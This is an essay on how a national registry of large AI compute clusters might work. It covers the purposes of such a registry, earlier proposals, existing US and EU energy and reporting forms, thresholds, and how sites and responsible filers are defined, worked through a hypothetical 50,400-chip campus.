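# What operators of large compute clusters would declare to a national registry

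## What a compute registry is and what a declaration is for

A national compute registry would be a government record of the sites where very large numbers of AI chips run. The company running each site would file a declaration describing the site, its machines and the parties behind it, and would vouch for the declaration's accuracy. Officials could check the declaration against other records and, if necessary, against the site itself. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed such registries since 2023. They usually argue that training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, so a government that knows where those chips are also knows roughly where such training can happen.

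### What a large AI site contains, and who is behind it

A compute cluster is a group of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job together. Accelerators ("chips" for short) are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Manufacturers fit several accelerators into a server with ordinary processors and memory, and the servers go into steel cabinets called racks. Cables and switches connect the chips to each other, both within and between racks. During training, each chip handles only part of the work and has to keep exchanging results with the rest, so a warehouse full of unconnected chips would be of little use for a large model.

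Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A site therefore needs cooling to match its computing, as well as a high-capacity grid connection, its own generators, or both. Flaherty's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* quotes the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, who in early 2024 described AI supercomputers as filling buildings the size of several football fields and drawing dozens of megawatts.

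A hypothetical campus, somewhat larger than that, has 700 racks of 72 chips, or 50,400 chips in total. Its servers, storage and network equipment draw 100 megawatts (MW) when everything is running, which engineers call the IT load. Cooling and power conversion losses add another 20 MW, so the site peaks at 120 MW. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 120 divided by 100, or 1.2. Including its share of the other equipment, cooling and losses, each chip accounts for about 2.4 kilowatts.

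To get the campus's total performance, assume that each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit operations a second. "16-bit" is the precision of the numbers, and "dense" means that the figure takes no credit for multiplications by zero that a chip can skip. (Makers often advertise a higher "sparse" figure that does.) A real operator would take the number from the data sheet for its own chip model. The sum is then

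50,400 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

That is a ceiling. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and a real job gets a fraction of it.

Up to six kinds of party can have a stake in such a site. One party owns the land, and another may own the building and lease it out. The chips can belong to a third, perhaps a lender or leasing firm with no staff on site. The operator runs the site day to day and may not own the land, the building or the chips. Tenants lease space or reserve large blocks of chips; on the example campus, three tenants hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the chips, or 30,240, 12,600 and 7,560. The tenants in turn serve end users, the people and firms whose work runs on the chips.

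One company can fill several of these roles, but AI developers often use sites run by other companies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that most AI development happens on rented chips that developers access remotely. A declaration therefore has many items, because the landowner may know nothing about the chips, and the operator knows who has reserved them but not necessarily what a tenant's own customers do with them.

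### A registry records, a licence permits

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a registry as a central database of information about particular products, services or economic actors. A registrar has to enter any complete and truthful filing, whereas a licensing officer can turn one down, and the activity stays illegal until the officer agrees. Some laws use both registration and licensing. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, companies register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and only the substances of high concern also need an authorization.

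The line between registration and other regulation can blur. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, distinguish registration from the licensing of lawyers and hospitals and say it need not bring other substantive duties. But they would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. A more recent US bill, which the law firm King & Spalding summarizes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, would combine a public register of frontier models (the most capable ones) with compulsory access for the National Security Agency, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance.

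The equivalent of those model proposals for compute would be a ban on switching on an undeclared site or selling chips to it. Registration would then be a condition of doing business, even though no official could refuse it. A registry that only fined operators for filing late or falsely would be much less restrictive. McKernon and colleagues say a registry should carry no licensing requirements or mandatory standards, but they want more than fines for models. They would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, and secondarily by fining developers.

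### What the record would be for

The most commonly cited purpose of a registry is to know who could train the largest models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, urged the federal government to track the data centers capable of producing frontier models efficiently. A chip count and a description of the network provide much of the information needed. But Sastry and colleagues point out that the location and ownership of chips reveal only so much about their use when customers rent most of them. To learn who could train a model, as well as where, officials would also need to know who rents the chips.

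Export control needs different facts. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range that shows how little is known. A domestic operator's declaration can show whether the chips a maker sold to a given site are still there, but only if it includes serial numbers and purchase records, because a total would not reveal that chips had been swapped. It cannot reveal chips in a foreign warehouse.

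Chips can also stay in a permitted country while the wrong party controls them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Whatever the outcome of that case, a registry meant to catch such arrangements has to record who ultimately owns the companies involved and who the tenants are, since a tenant abroad can use a chip over the network without owning it.

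Grid planners want simpler information. Eric Masanet, an environmental scientist at UC Santa Barbara, told Congress in early 2026 that very few data center operators disclose their energy and water use, so analysts have to make assumptions, as reported in FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*. Senator Warner's office (2026) makes the same point on behalf of states and localities. For the example campus, a planner needs the address, the 120 MW peak, the date when the load arrives and some idea of how it varies, but does not need to know which model is being trained.

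In an emergency, regulators need a person to call. Sastry and colleagues imagine regulators tracing harmful output to a model, then working with the company that hosts it to shut the system down and find out who deployed it. Ordinary company registers already name an agent, but McKernon and colleagues describe that agent's job as accepting legal papers. An emergency requires someone who answers at any hour and can cut power to particular racks, as well as a list showing whose racks they are.

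The last purpose is to prepare for rules that do not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let data centers with more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia training chip) keep operating only if they were monitored. A government that signed such an agreement would first have to know which sites those are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips at random from a directory and examine what each has been used for. Inspectors could not pick a chip that was missing from the directory.

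The table shows which items of a declaration matter for each of these purposes. An item marked "Useful" helps or serves as a cross-check but is not essential.

| Purpose | Site and contact | Owners | Chips and origin | Network | Power | Tenants | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can train the largest models | needed | useful | needed | needed | useful | needed | useful |
| Export controls | needed | needed | needed | – | – | useful | – |
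| Foreign control | needed | needed | useful | – | – | needed | – |
| Grid planning | needed | – | – | – | needed | – | useful |
| Emergencies | needed | useful | – | useful | useful | needed | – |
| Baseline for later rules | needed | useful | needed | needed | useful | useful | useful |

Only the first column holds all the way down. A legislature that cares about the grid alone has no good reason to ask for tenants' names, and one that worries about foreign control can leave the network out. (There are further purposes. The economist Diane Coyle, also in Flaherty's report, suggests that monitoring hardware would help competition authorities to keep the largest technology companies in check.)

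### The early proposals

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 come in two types, according to whether the record follows the chip or the place where chips gather.

Shavit's proposal, from March 2023, is a directory of chips. Each chip carries a unique identifier, and the directory would tie that identifier to an owner from the factory onwards, with an update whenever the owner resells the chip or it breaks. He thought this practical because few plants can make such chips and the buyers are mostly data center operators, who are well placed to track them. An essay in Asterisk presented the idea to a wider public and compared the register with those for cars and company shares. Its writer worked at the AI developer Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues described an international version in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer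 to a ledger that auditors could check. They credited the ledger partly to Shavit and partly to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), and noted that they differed widely among themselves on which of their paper's mechanisms would be desirable at all. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extended the proposed reporting to the factories' production volumes.

The other type starts from the cluster. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters. After the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a standing registry in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*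 (2024). It wanted the department to list every large aggregation of advanced chips in the United States, down to the individual GPUs. Data centers would report their chip models, numbers and aggregate computing power, update the figures regularly and give prompt notice of big acquisitions. Chip makers would separately report large sales and what they knew about the buyers, so officials could check one set of reports against the other.

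The institute used the order's definition of a "large" cluster, which is a set of machines in one data center, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. The example campus exceeds that capacity by 26%. In its comment, the institute suggested that 10¹⁹ might be a better threshold, because a cluster of exactly 10²⁰ could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 11 days (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ is a million seconds), and the order required developers to report models at that training size. The campus would need about nine days for such a run at its theoretical maximum, or 23 days if its chips achieved 40% of it.

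The choice of threshold matters even more when tenants share a campus. The largest tenant's 30,240 chips can perform about 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is below the order's threshold. A registry of sites would list the campus, but a rule that applied to anyone holding 10²⁰ operations a second of capacity would miss all three tenants. Lowering that threshold to 10¹⁹ would cover them all.

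Whether it is better to track chips or sites depends on whom the registry has to monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips, because a secret data center may be hard to find, developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch. They have in mind a hostile, well-funded state. But a domestic registry mostly deals with companies that operate in the open, and a chip ledger doesn't list megawatts, tenants or a contact person. The Future of Life Institute's combination, a record of sites that also lists the chips in each, seems more useful for the purposes above.

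### The case against

The most basic objection to a registry is that a list does nothing by itself. A supporter writing in Asterisk concedes that a compute governance regime is "only as good as the standards it enforces". If the government learns that the example campus could train a very large model in under a month, but no law covers such training, the knowledge changes little. Hadfield and colleagues answer that registration comes first because governments cannot aim a rule at an industry they cannot see, and that running a register builds officials' expertise. That is fair, but it only promises later benefits. I think a better answer is that several of the purposes need no new AI rule, since export controls are already law and utilities already have to plan. The objection still largely applies to the first purpose.

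McKernon and colleagues would keep the cost of reporting down by asking mainly for information that companies already have and by making them confirm or correct their entries twice a year. This works better for some items in a compute registry than for others. Cloud providers commonly bill by the chip-hour, so they have to know how many chips each customer uses. But tracing a building's ultimate owners through a chain of investment funds takes considerable work, and the operator may have no right to that information.

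Sastry and colleagues themselves warn about theft. They write that companies' reports of their computing use, once collected by a regulator, would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage", and even an official who left for a competitor could do damage. Hadfield and colleagues propose a secure office and duties of confidentiality. McKernon and colleagues would ask only for what the registry's purposes require, which also limits the damage if a break-in occurs. Outsiders can often work out roughly which companies have the most computing power, so a site's tenants and what they run are more sensitive than the site's existence.

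Finally, dishonest companies may not file. Hadfield and colleagues see this as a reason to have a registry, because most filers will be harmless and the few operators who dodge an easy duty will draw scrutiny. But an operator who never files will draw scrutiny only if somebody learns of the site another way, such as from a chip maker's sales records or the load on a substation. Without such a source, the registry would list the operators least likely to cause trouble and miss the others.

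## What governments already ask operators to report

The US government has come closest to a compute registry with *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. BIS never put the rule into force. The forms that governments do use, or plan to use soon, come mostly from energy and environment agencies and cover electricity and water.

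### The 2023 order and the rule that followed

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. BIS first collected information under the order through a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security. So a company that owned a very large cluster and rented all of it out might never have received the survey.

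The rule BIS proposed that September would have closed this gap, because having a large enough cluster would have been enough to make a company report. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and every organization set up under US law, including its foreign branches. A US company could therefore have had to report a cluster in Norway.

BIS kept the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second but changed other parts of the definition. The links between machines had to be faster than 300 gigabits a second instead of 100, so a cluster wired at 200 gigabits would have come under the order but not the rule. BIS also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, which makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

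The rule also covered how to count operations. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and BIS wanted each such step counted as two operations, as the industry does. If the operator of the example campus counted it as one, the campus's total would fall from 1.26 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, below the threshold. BIS also excluded sparsity but didn't name a precision, so the same chips could have different totals. Many AI chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. At that ratio, the largest tenant's 30,240 chips do 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the threshold, and 1.5 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit, which is above it.

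An operator above the threshold would first have notified BIS by email. Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each would cover the operator's plans for the next six months. An operator planning to start acquiring a cluster on December 1 would first report it in July, four and a half months ahead, because the April notice would cover plans only up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the operator would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. An operator with nothing new to report would have to confirm that every quarter, but could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

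That last provision suits a survey of new projects better than a register. The regulation's text makes "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster reportable but omits the order's word "possess". Under a literal reading, a company that reported its cluster and kept running it could stop filing in less than two years, and BIS would no longer know whether the machines were still there. In its introduction to the rule, however, BIS says the duty lasts as long as the company meets the reporting requirements. A final version would have had to settle which reading was right.

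The follow-up questions had to cover four topics, all concerning models: training activities and their security; the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave; and other matters of safety and reliability. BIS could also ask about other things, and it would presumably have asked for a cluster's location and computing power, since the order required both. But BIS never listed any cluster items in the regulation, so an operator could not have learned from it what a declaration would contain.

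BIS promised to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The same law allows a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for willful refusal. The fine is small for a company with 50,400 chips, but the prison term might deter its executives.

Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal closed on October 11, 2024, and three months later President Trump revoked the order that had told BIS to collect the information. In February 2026 the proposal's record still listed no final rule. The revocation did not remove the power to collect the information. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, under a delegation from an older executive order, and had justified the questions as a study of whether US industry could supply the military with AI. As long as Congress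 keeps that act in force, a president could order the survey again without a new law.

### The energy surveys

Electricity reporting has a longer history, including several failures. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* explains that no federal system tracks what data centers use, because surveys of utilities sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so outsiders have to estimate it. A Harvard-led team located 403 very large US data centers and used their power capacity to calculate a theoretical consumption of about 82 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 2% of the country's electricity. The team estimated that data centers used about 15% of the electricity sold in Virginia, whereas the utility Dominion Energy estimated that they bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two percentages have different bases, and the team counted only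 facilities it could verify, but the range is still too wide to be of much use to planners.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, has tried asking the companies directly. It approached 50 facilities for a pilot study reported in 2021 and got nine responses (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2024 it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are a kind of data center, but stopped after two mining companies sued. The companies called the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

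The agency then started again more cautiously, with three voluntary pilots that EIA (2026) announced in March. The pilots used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews around Washington, DC. EIA had identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas, and it asked each to report on at least one data center's energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling. That same month, Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office published a letter asking the agency to collect hourly, annual and peak consumption and the rates that data centers pay, and noting that it can legally require answers. EIA replied that it was using the pilots to find out which questions would produce good data, and that it planned to develop a mandatory survey afterwards.

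EIA formally proposed Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, on November 27, 2026. Every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity would file the form once a year, starting in 2027, with figures for the previous year. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents. EIA did not say in the notice whether answering would be mandatory, though its reply to the senators suggests that it intends to make it so. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget office.

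The agency also did not publish the questions with the notice, and described them only as covering energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the agency defined a facility as a separate building or a clearly marked area that houses IT equipment, together with its backup power and cooling. The definition also includes a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, so the example campus would file as a site, regardless of how many tenants it had.

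### Asking the utility instead

A government can also get much of this information from the company that sells the electricity. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, according to Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique*, takes this route in part. It requires EIA to revise Form 861, the annual return that utilities file, so that computing sites appear in it, as 商傳媒 reports. (Federal regulators have separately approved a register of loads above 50 MW, which utilities would also fill in.)

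Virginia goes further. Its General Assembly lists, among the reports due each year, one that combines data centers' contracts with utilities, including their electric load, with usage figures from water providers and permit records for generators. Operators don't have to supply any of it, which saves them work and makes false figures less likely, since a utility has no obvious reason to help a customer hide its load. But a utility knows only how much electricity a customer uses, so it can't supply a chip count, and it may know the customer only as a shell company.

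Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the version of the bill released on September 30, which defined a data center in more than one way. The transmission pricing provisions required a connection to the high-voltage grid but set no minimum size. The protections for other ratepayers began at 20 MW, which could be spread over several sites under common ownership. The reporting requirement covered an end user, "or group of co-located end-users", whose main purpose is to house computing equipment. Congress changed the bill before passing it into law, but a project could well be covered by one part of such a law but not another.

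### Environmental reports and the European database

Some legislators want operators to report on more than electricity. H.R. 9183, a House bill from June 2026, would require them to report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes how it would work. The bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. EPA would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. If an operator failed to file, the agency would first ask it to comply, and after six months could impose a penalty based on the size of the facility and the length of the delay. The bill sets no dollar amount. It was referred to two committees, and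 if it has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Clean Cloud Act would give EPA and EIA authority to collect data on the annual electricity consumption of data centers and crypto-mining sites, according to Offutt and Zhu (2026), two analysts at the Congressional Research Service. A pending U.S. Senate bill, S. 4213, also covers water, measured in gallons consumed on site, and takes one of its efficiency measures from an international standard. Borrowing definitions is useful because two operators can otherwise report very different "water use" if only one includes the water evaporated by the power station that supplies it.

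On the governor's instructions, Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, has already sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data center projects. The questions covered the projects' effects on nearby communities, their tax breaks and the resources they will need. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT had promised to publish only totals. When it later asked for permission to release individual answers on energy, water, noise and location, six projects agreed. An ERCOT official thought the companies were worried about revealing exact coordinates, so ERCOT offered to publish the county instead.

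Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report to a European Union database every year. They give each site's name, location, owner and operator, floor area, energy and water consumption, use of waste heat and share of renewable energy. They also report server and storage capacity and the volume of data traffic in and out, which the American energy proposals leave out or leave vague. The public sees only totals for each country and for the Union. The server capacity figure is the sum of performance ratings that manufacturers declare under EU product rules. It measures general computing, so it would be a poor guide to how many accelerators a site has.

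### The forms side by side

| | Commerce rule (2024) | Form EIA-872 | H.R. 9183 | Texas audit | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Whoever acquires, develops or comes to possess a cluster | Data center companies | Operators | Project developers | Owners and operators |
| From what size | Over 10²⁰ operations a second, links over 300 Gbit/s | 1 MW of IT capacity | Over 50 MW peak load or rated capacity | Over 400 projects | 500 kW of IT power |
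| How often | Quarterly | Yearly | Yearly | Once | Yearly |
| Site, energy and water | Location (from the order) | Energy use, physical and operational features | All environmental impacts | Energy, water, noise, location | Location, floor area, energy, water, waste heat |
| Owners, chips, network, tenants, utilization | Total computing power (from the order) | Questions unpublished; the pilots asked for "server metrics" | None named | None among the topics made public | Owner and operator, server and storage capacity, data traffic |
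| Public? | No | Totals only | Yes, except trade secrets and the like | Totals; individual answers by consent | Totals only |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | None stated | Amount left to EPA | None announced | Set by each member state |
| Status, December 2026 | Never made final | Open for comment | In committee | Nearly complete | In force |

The thresholds are easier to compare when expressed in chips. With the example campus's equipment, the EU's 500 kilowatts of IT power would supply 252 chips and EIA's 1 MW would supply 504. The 50 MW in H.R. 9183 can refer to a site's whole load, including cooling, which at a PUE of 1.2 is enough for 21,000 chips. The order's 10²⁰ operations a second would take 40,000 chips, drawing about 95 MW in all.

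Those equivalents will shift as chips improve. If the next generation does twice as much arithmetic per watt, a cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second will need less than 48 MW, and H.R. 9183 would miss a cluster that the order would have caught. A threshold in operations has the opposite problem, because it covers smaller sites each year. BIS expected to revise its figure for that reason. A registry meant to track large training runs would do better with a threshold in operations that officials revise regularly, perhaps alongside a threshold in megawatts as a check that does not depend on the operator's calculation of computing power.

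Together, these forms would give a compute registry nearly complete information on sites and electricity, but little else. None of the five is known to cover the number and model of accelerators or who rents them. Even the "total computing power" reported under the order is hard to check. A figure of 1.26 × 10²⁰ could mean 50,400 chips like those on the example campus or 126,000 older chips with 40% of the speed, and an official would need to know which to compare it with a chip maker's sales records. The EU database includes the owner's name, but not who ultimately controls that owner. Governments concerned about foreign control tend to collect that information elsewhere, such as in Australia's register of critical infrastructure.

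The gap mostly follows from what the collecting agencies do. EIA produces energy statistics and has no use for a list of tenants. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes expanding EIA's role slightly to include collecting the type of work at each site, training or inference (running a finished model for its users). ARI notes that published estimates of the electricity behind a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours because researchers have little measured data. Separating training from inference would help a compute registry too, though it would not show whose training it was.

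Another agency also could not simply reuse EIA's answers, because EIA plans to collect them under a confidentiality statute for official statistics, which restricts them to statistical purposes. An export-control officer could see how much electricity Virginia's data centers used in total, but could not check the example campus's form to see whether its load matched its declared chips. A registry would have to ask for the electricity figures again, or Congress would have to write a different rule on sharing.

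### What it costs to answer

Industry usually objects to the burden of reporting, which EIA has estimated for Form EIA-872. The 1,400 respondents would spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on it, or about 8.7 hours each. At the agency's assumed rate of $94.94 an hour, that is roughly $830 per respondent and $1.16 million in total. EIA asks less of some other industries. It expects its new annual survey of manufacturers to take 4,500 filers 8,484 hours, or about 1.9 hours each.

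At the example campus, $830 would be a negligible expense. If electricity cost $100 a megawatt-hour, the site would spend that much on power every four minutes at full load. Even a 1 MW data center with the same PUE would spend it in only about seven hours.

The Commerce rule would have required far more time from far fewer companies. BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds. With 15 companies, the average would have been about 333 hours each. Most of that time would probably have gone to questions about models and safety tests. BIS gave no separate estimate for declaring clusters, so the figure is a poor guide to how long that would take.

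Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a broader concern in October 2025, when he vetoed AB 93, a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use. He wrote that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details without understanding their full effect on businesses and their customers. The hours spent filling in forms don't capture that effect, because a company may worry more that a competitor will work out its expansion plans from its power figures, or that each new form will define the same quantity slightly differently. The worry about definitions seems well founded, given how many thresholds and meanings of "data center" are already in use. California's later AB 1577 adds another threshold, at 10 MW.

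By 2026 legislators had moved toward mandatory reporting. The 2024 Senate forerunner of H.R. 9183 would only have set up a voluntary system, and it did not define which data centers it covered. In the Texas audit, nearly all the companies answered a questionnaire far longer than most of the proposals here would require, which weakens the claim that companies cannot cope with detailed questions. Many of them need ERCOT's cooperation to connect to the grid, which may explain why the audit had a much higher response rate than EIA's early pilot, which received nine replies from 50 facilities. But only six out of more than 400 consented to publication, which suggests that companies would resist a registry most strongly over who could read their answers.

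## Identifying the site and the party that must file

An operator must know which buildings to include before it can count chips or add up megawatts. On the example campus, which buildings count together can determine whether anyone has to file. Suppose the campus has two buildings, with 12 halls (the rooms that hold the racks) in Building A and eight in Building B. Each hall has 35 racks, 2,520 chips and 5 MW of IT load. Building A has 30,240 chips and peaks at 72 MW, while Building B has 20,160 chips and peaks at 48 MW. Together they exceed both 10²⁰ operations a second and the 50 MW threshold in several American proposals, but neither building reaches the computing threshold alone, and Building B also stays under the power threshold.

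### Drawing the boundary

California's AB 1577 and a draft by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), both from 2026, define the site quite differently. AB 1577, which Governor Newsom signed in September, requires data centers to report to the California Energy Commission. NERC writes the reliability rules for the high-voltage grid, and in July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) ordered it to write criteria for registering the companies behind large computing loads. NERC sent FERC its proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

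The final text of the California law, in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), defines a data center as "a facility, or part of a facility" that houses computing equipment, with its power and cooling, mainly to process, store or distribute data. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) quotes NERC's August draft, which defines a "Computational Load Site" as "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location". The site must primarily contain IT infrastructure and draw power through equipment connected to the high-voltage grid.

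The words "part of a facility" allow a data center to be as small as one hall. If a bank ran 5,000 accelerators drawing 12 MW in the basement of its headquarters, the basement could be a data center in California. It would not be a Computational Load Site, however large it was, because the building primarily contains offices. NERC's phrase "one or more buildings" takes in a whole campus. AB 1577 leaves "facility" undefined, so Buildings A and B could be one data center or two.

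NERC's grid condition would exclude a site that runs entirely on its own gas turbines. AB 1577 has no such condition. Under an earlier version, described in the California Senate's bill analysis *AB 1577*, the duty to file would have begun when the electric utility energized the site. The final law refers only to energization.

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) leaves the phrase "at a single location" out of its summary of the draft. Without that phrase, a company with buildings in two states could claim to have one site. NERC's April draft counted the load at a single point of interconnection, so an operator might have split a campus by giving it two grid connections. The August draft counts the load at all of a site's connections.

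A compute registry could take the broader part of each definition. A site would be all the buildings, containers and supporting equipment on adjoining land where one operator or several companies under common control run accelerators. The definition would cover data halls in buildings with another main purpose and sites with no grid connection.

### Position, stage and contact

The operator would give coordinates for each building and an outline of the whole site, because a large campus may have several street addresses and a new one on farmland may have none. AB 1577 requires every address associated with the data center but no coordinates. A latitude with four decimal places is precise to about 11 meters, enough to tell neighboring buildings apart. Officials could compare these declarations with satellite images. With the county's parcel numbers, they could also look up the landowner and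 the building permits, and see whether the same company owns empty land next door.

AB 1577 requires the total floor area and the area IT equipment occupies, which may be enough for energy statistics. A compute registry would also need a numbered list of halls, so that the operator could assign each batch of chips and each tenant to a hall that an inspector could find.

The operator would mark each building as planned, under construction, powered, running or closed, and would give the date of first power, which is the day electricity from any source first reached a hall. These entries help officials avoid mistaking an empty building for a running cluster, because a finished building with a large substation may wait months for its chips.

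Utilities also know some of these dates. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, could start collecting them for its register of large loads on October 12, 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Kearney's *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données* lists in-service dates and ramp-up schedules among the details the register could provide. If a utility had energized Building B in January and the cluster's operator still listed it as under construction in June, a registrar with access to both records could ask why.

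The operator would list planned expansions separately, with their expected power and date, so that nobody adds them to the current total. AB 1577 instead requires the peak capacity from the operator's connection request, which may include capacity for buildings that are never built.

Grid faults are one more reason to want a contact who answers at any hour. Meier reports that on July 22, 2026, roughly 3.8 gigawatts of data center load, about the peak demand of 32 example campuses, dropped off the grid in Dominion's territory after a fault. NERC's draft standards would require site operators to keep a working line to grid controllers, detect when it fails and train staff to follow spoken instructions. AB 1577 requires only a name and contact information, which could be an office email address. A registry should ask for the phone number of a staffed control room and a backup number, and officials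 should call both from time to time.

### Who signs when a building has tenants

AB 1577 places the duty to file on the "owner or operator", which it defines as whoever runs "the entire data center facility" from day to day. Having tenants who rent space or keep their own equipment there does not shift that duty. Despite the word "owner", a company that owns the building but has someone else run it does not have to file. This was a late change, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1577* (2026) describes a June version that required the owner to report.

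NERC's draft has two responsible parties. The Computational Load Owner "owns and maintains" the site, and the Computational Load Operator operates it. Suppose an investment fund owns the example campus, a data center company runs its power, cooling and security, and three tenants fill the halls with their own racks.

| Party | AB 1577 | NERC's August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fund | No duty | Registers as owner, if it also maintains the site |
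| Data center company | Files | Registers as operator |
| Three tenants | No duty | Probably no duty |

If the fund leaves maintenance to the data center company, no single party both owns and maintains the site, so on a literal reading it has no Computational Load Owner. NERC could solve this by deleting "and maintains" from the definition. The tenants' position is less certain than under AB 1577. NERC's definition of an operator lacks the word "entire", so a tenant that runs all of Building A might qualify. The April draft by NERC (2026) would have gone further by covering "the end-user or the entity that hosts end-users", which could have meant four registrants reporting the same load on this campus.

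The data center company can meter the electricity in each hall, and it knows the floor area, the cooling demand and the terms of each lease. But if a tenant locks its hall, the company cannot find out for itself how many chips the racks hold, which model they are, where the tenant bought them or what they are computing. A hall that draws 5 MW could contain 2,520 new chips or twice as many older ones that use half as much power each. NERC's draft standards have the same problem, because they require the site's owner to report the amount or percentage of IT infrastructure and its expected uses at least every 13 months, and an owner that leases out its halls can only report what its tenants tell it.

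An officer of the operator should sign for the site, power and contact fields, and attach a signed statement from each tenant about the equipment in its halls. The law would have to require tenants to provide this statement, because existing leases may give the operator no right to demand it.

Companies will have good reason to argue about these definitions, because being responsible for compliance can be expensive. According to Henry and Quigley (2026), in *Texas RE Update*, NERC's rules describe the purpose of registration as identifying who is responsible for compliance. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, a law firm's analysis, discusses an event in July 2024 when about 1,500 MW of load disappeared at once, and puts the penalty at $17.5 million for a data center that broke a standard meant to prevent such an event. A landlord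 facing that penalty might well claim that its tenants operate the site. A registry would need a default rule, such as making the building's owner file whenever nobody oversees the whole site.

### Hard cases

Campuses often grow one building at a time, so the site should keep the same registry number and the operator should add a line for each new building. If the operator of the example campus filed separately for Building B, a registry with a 50 MW threshold would omit that building. If it filed for the full 120 MW without withdrawing the earlier filing for Building A, the registry would count Building A twice and show 192 MW.

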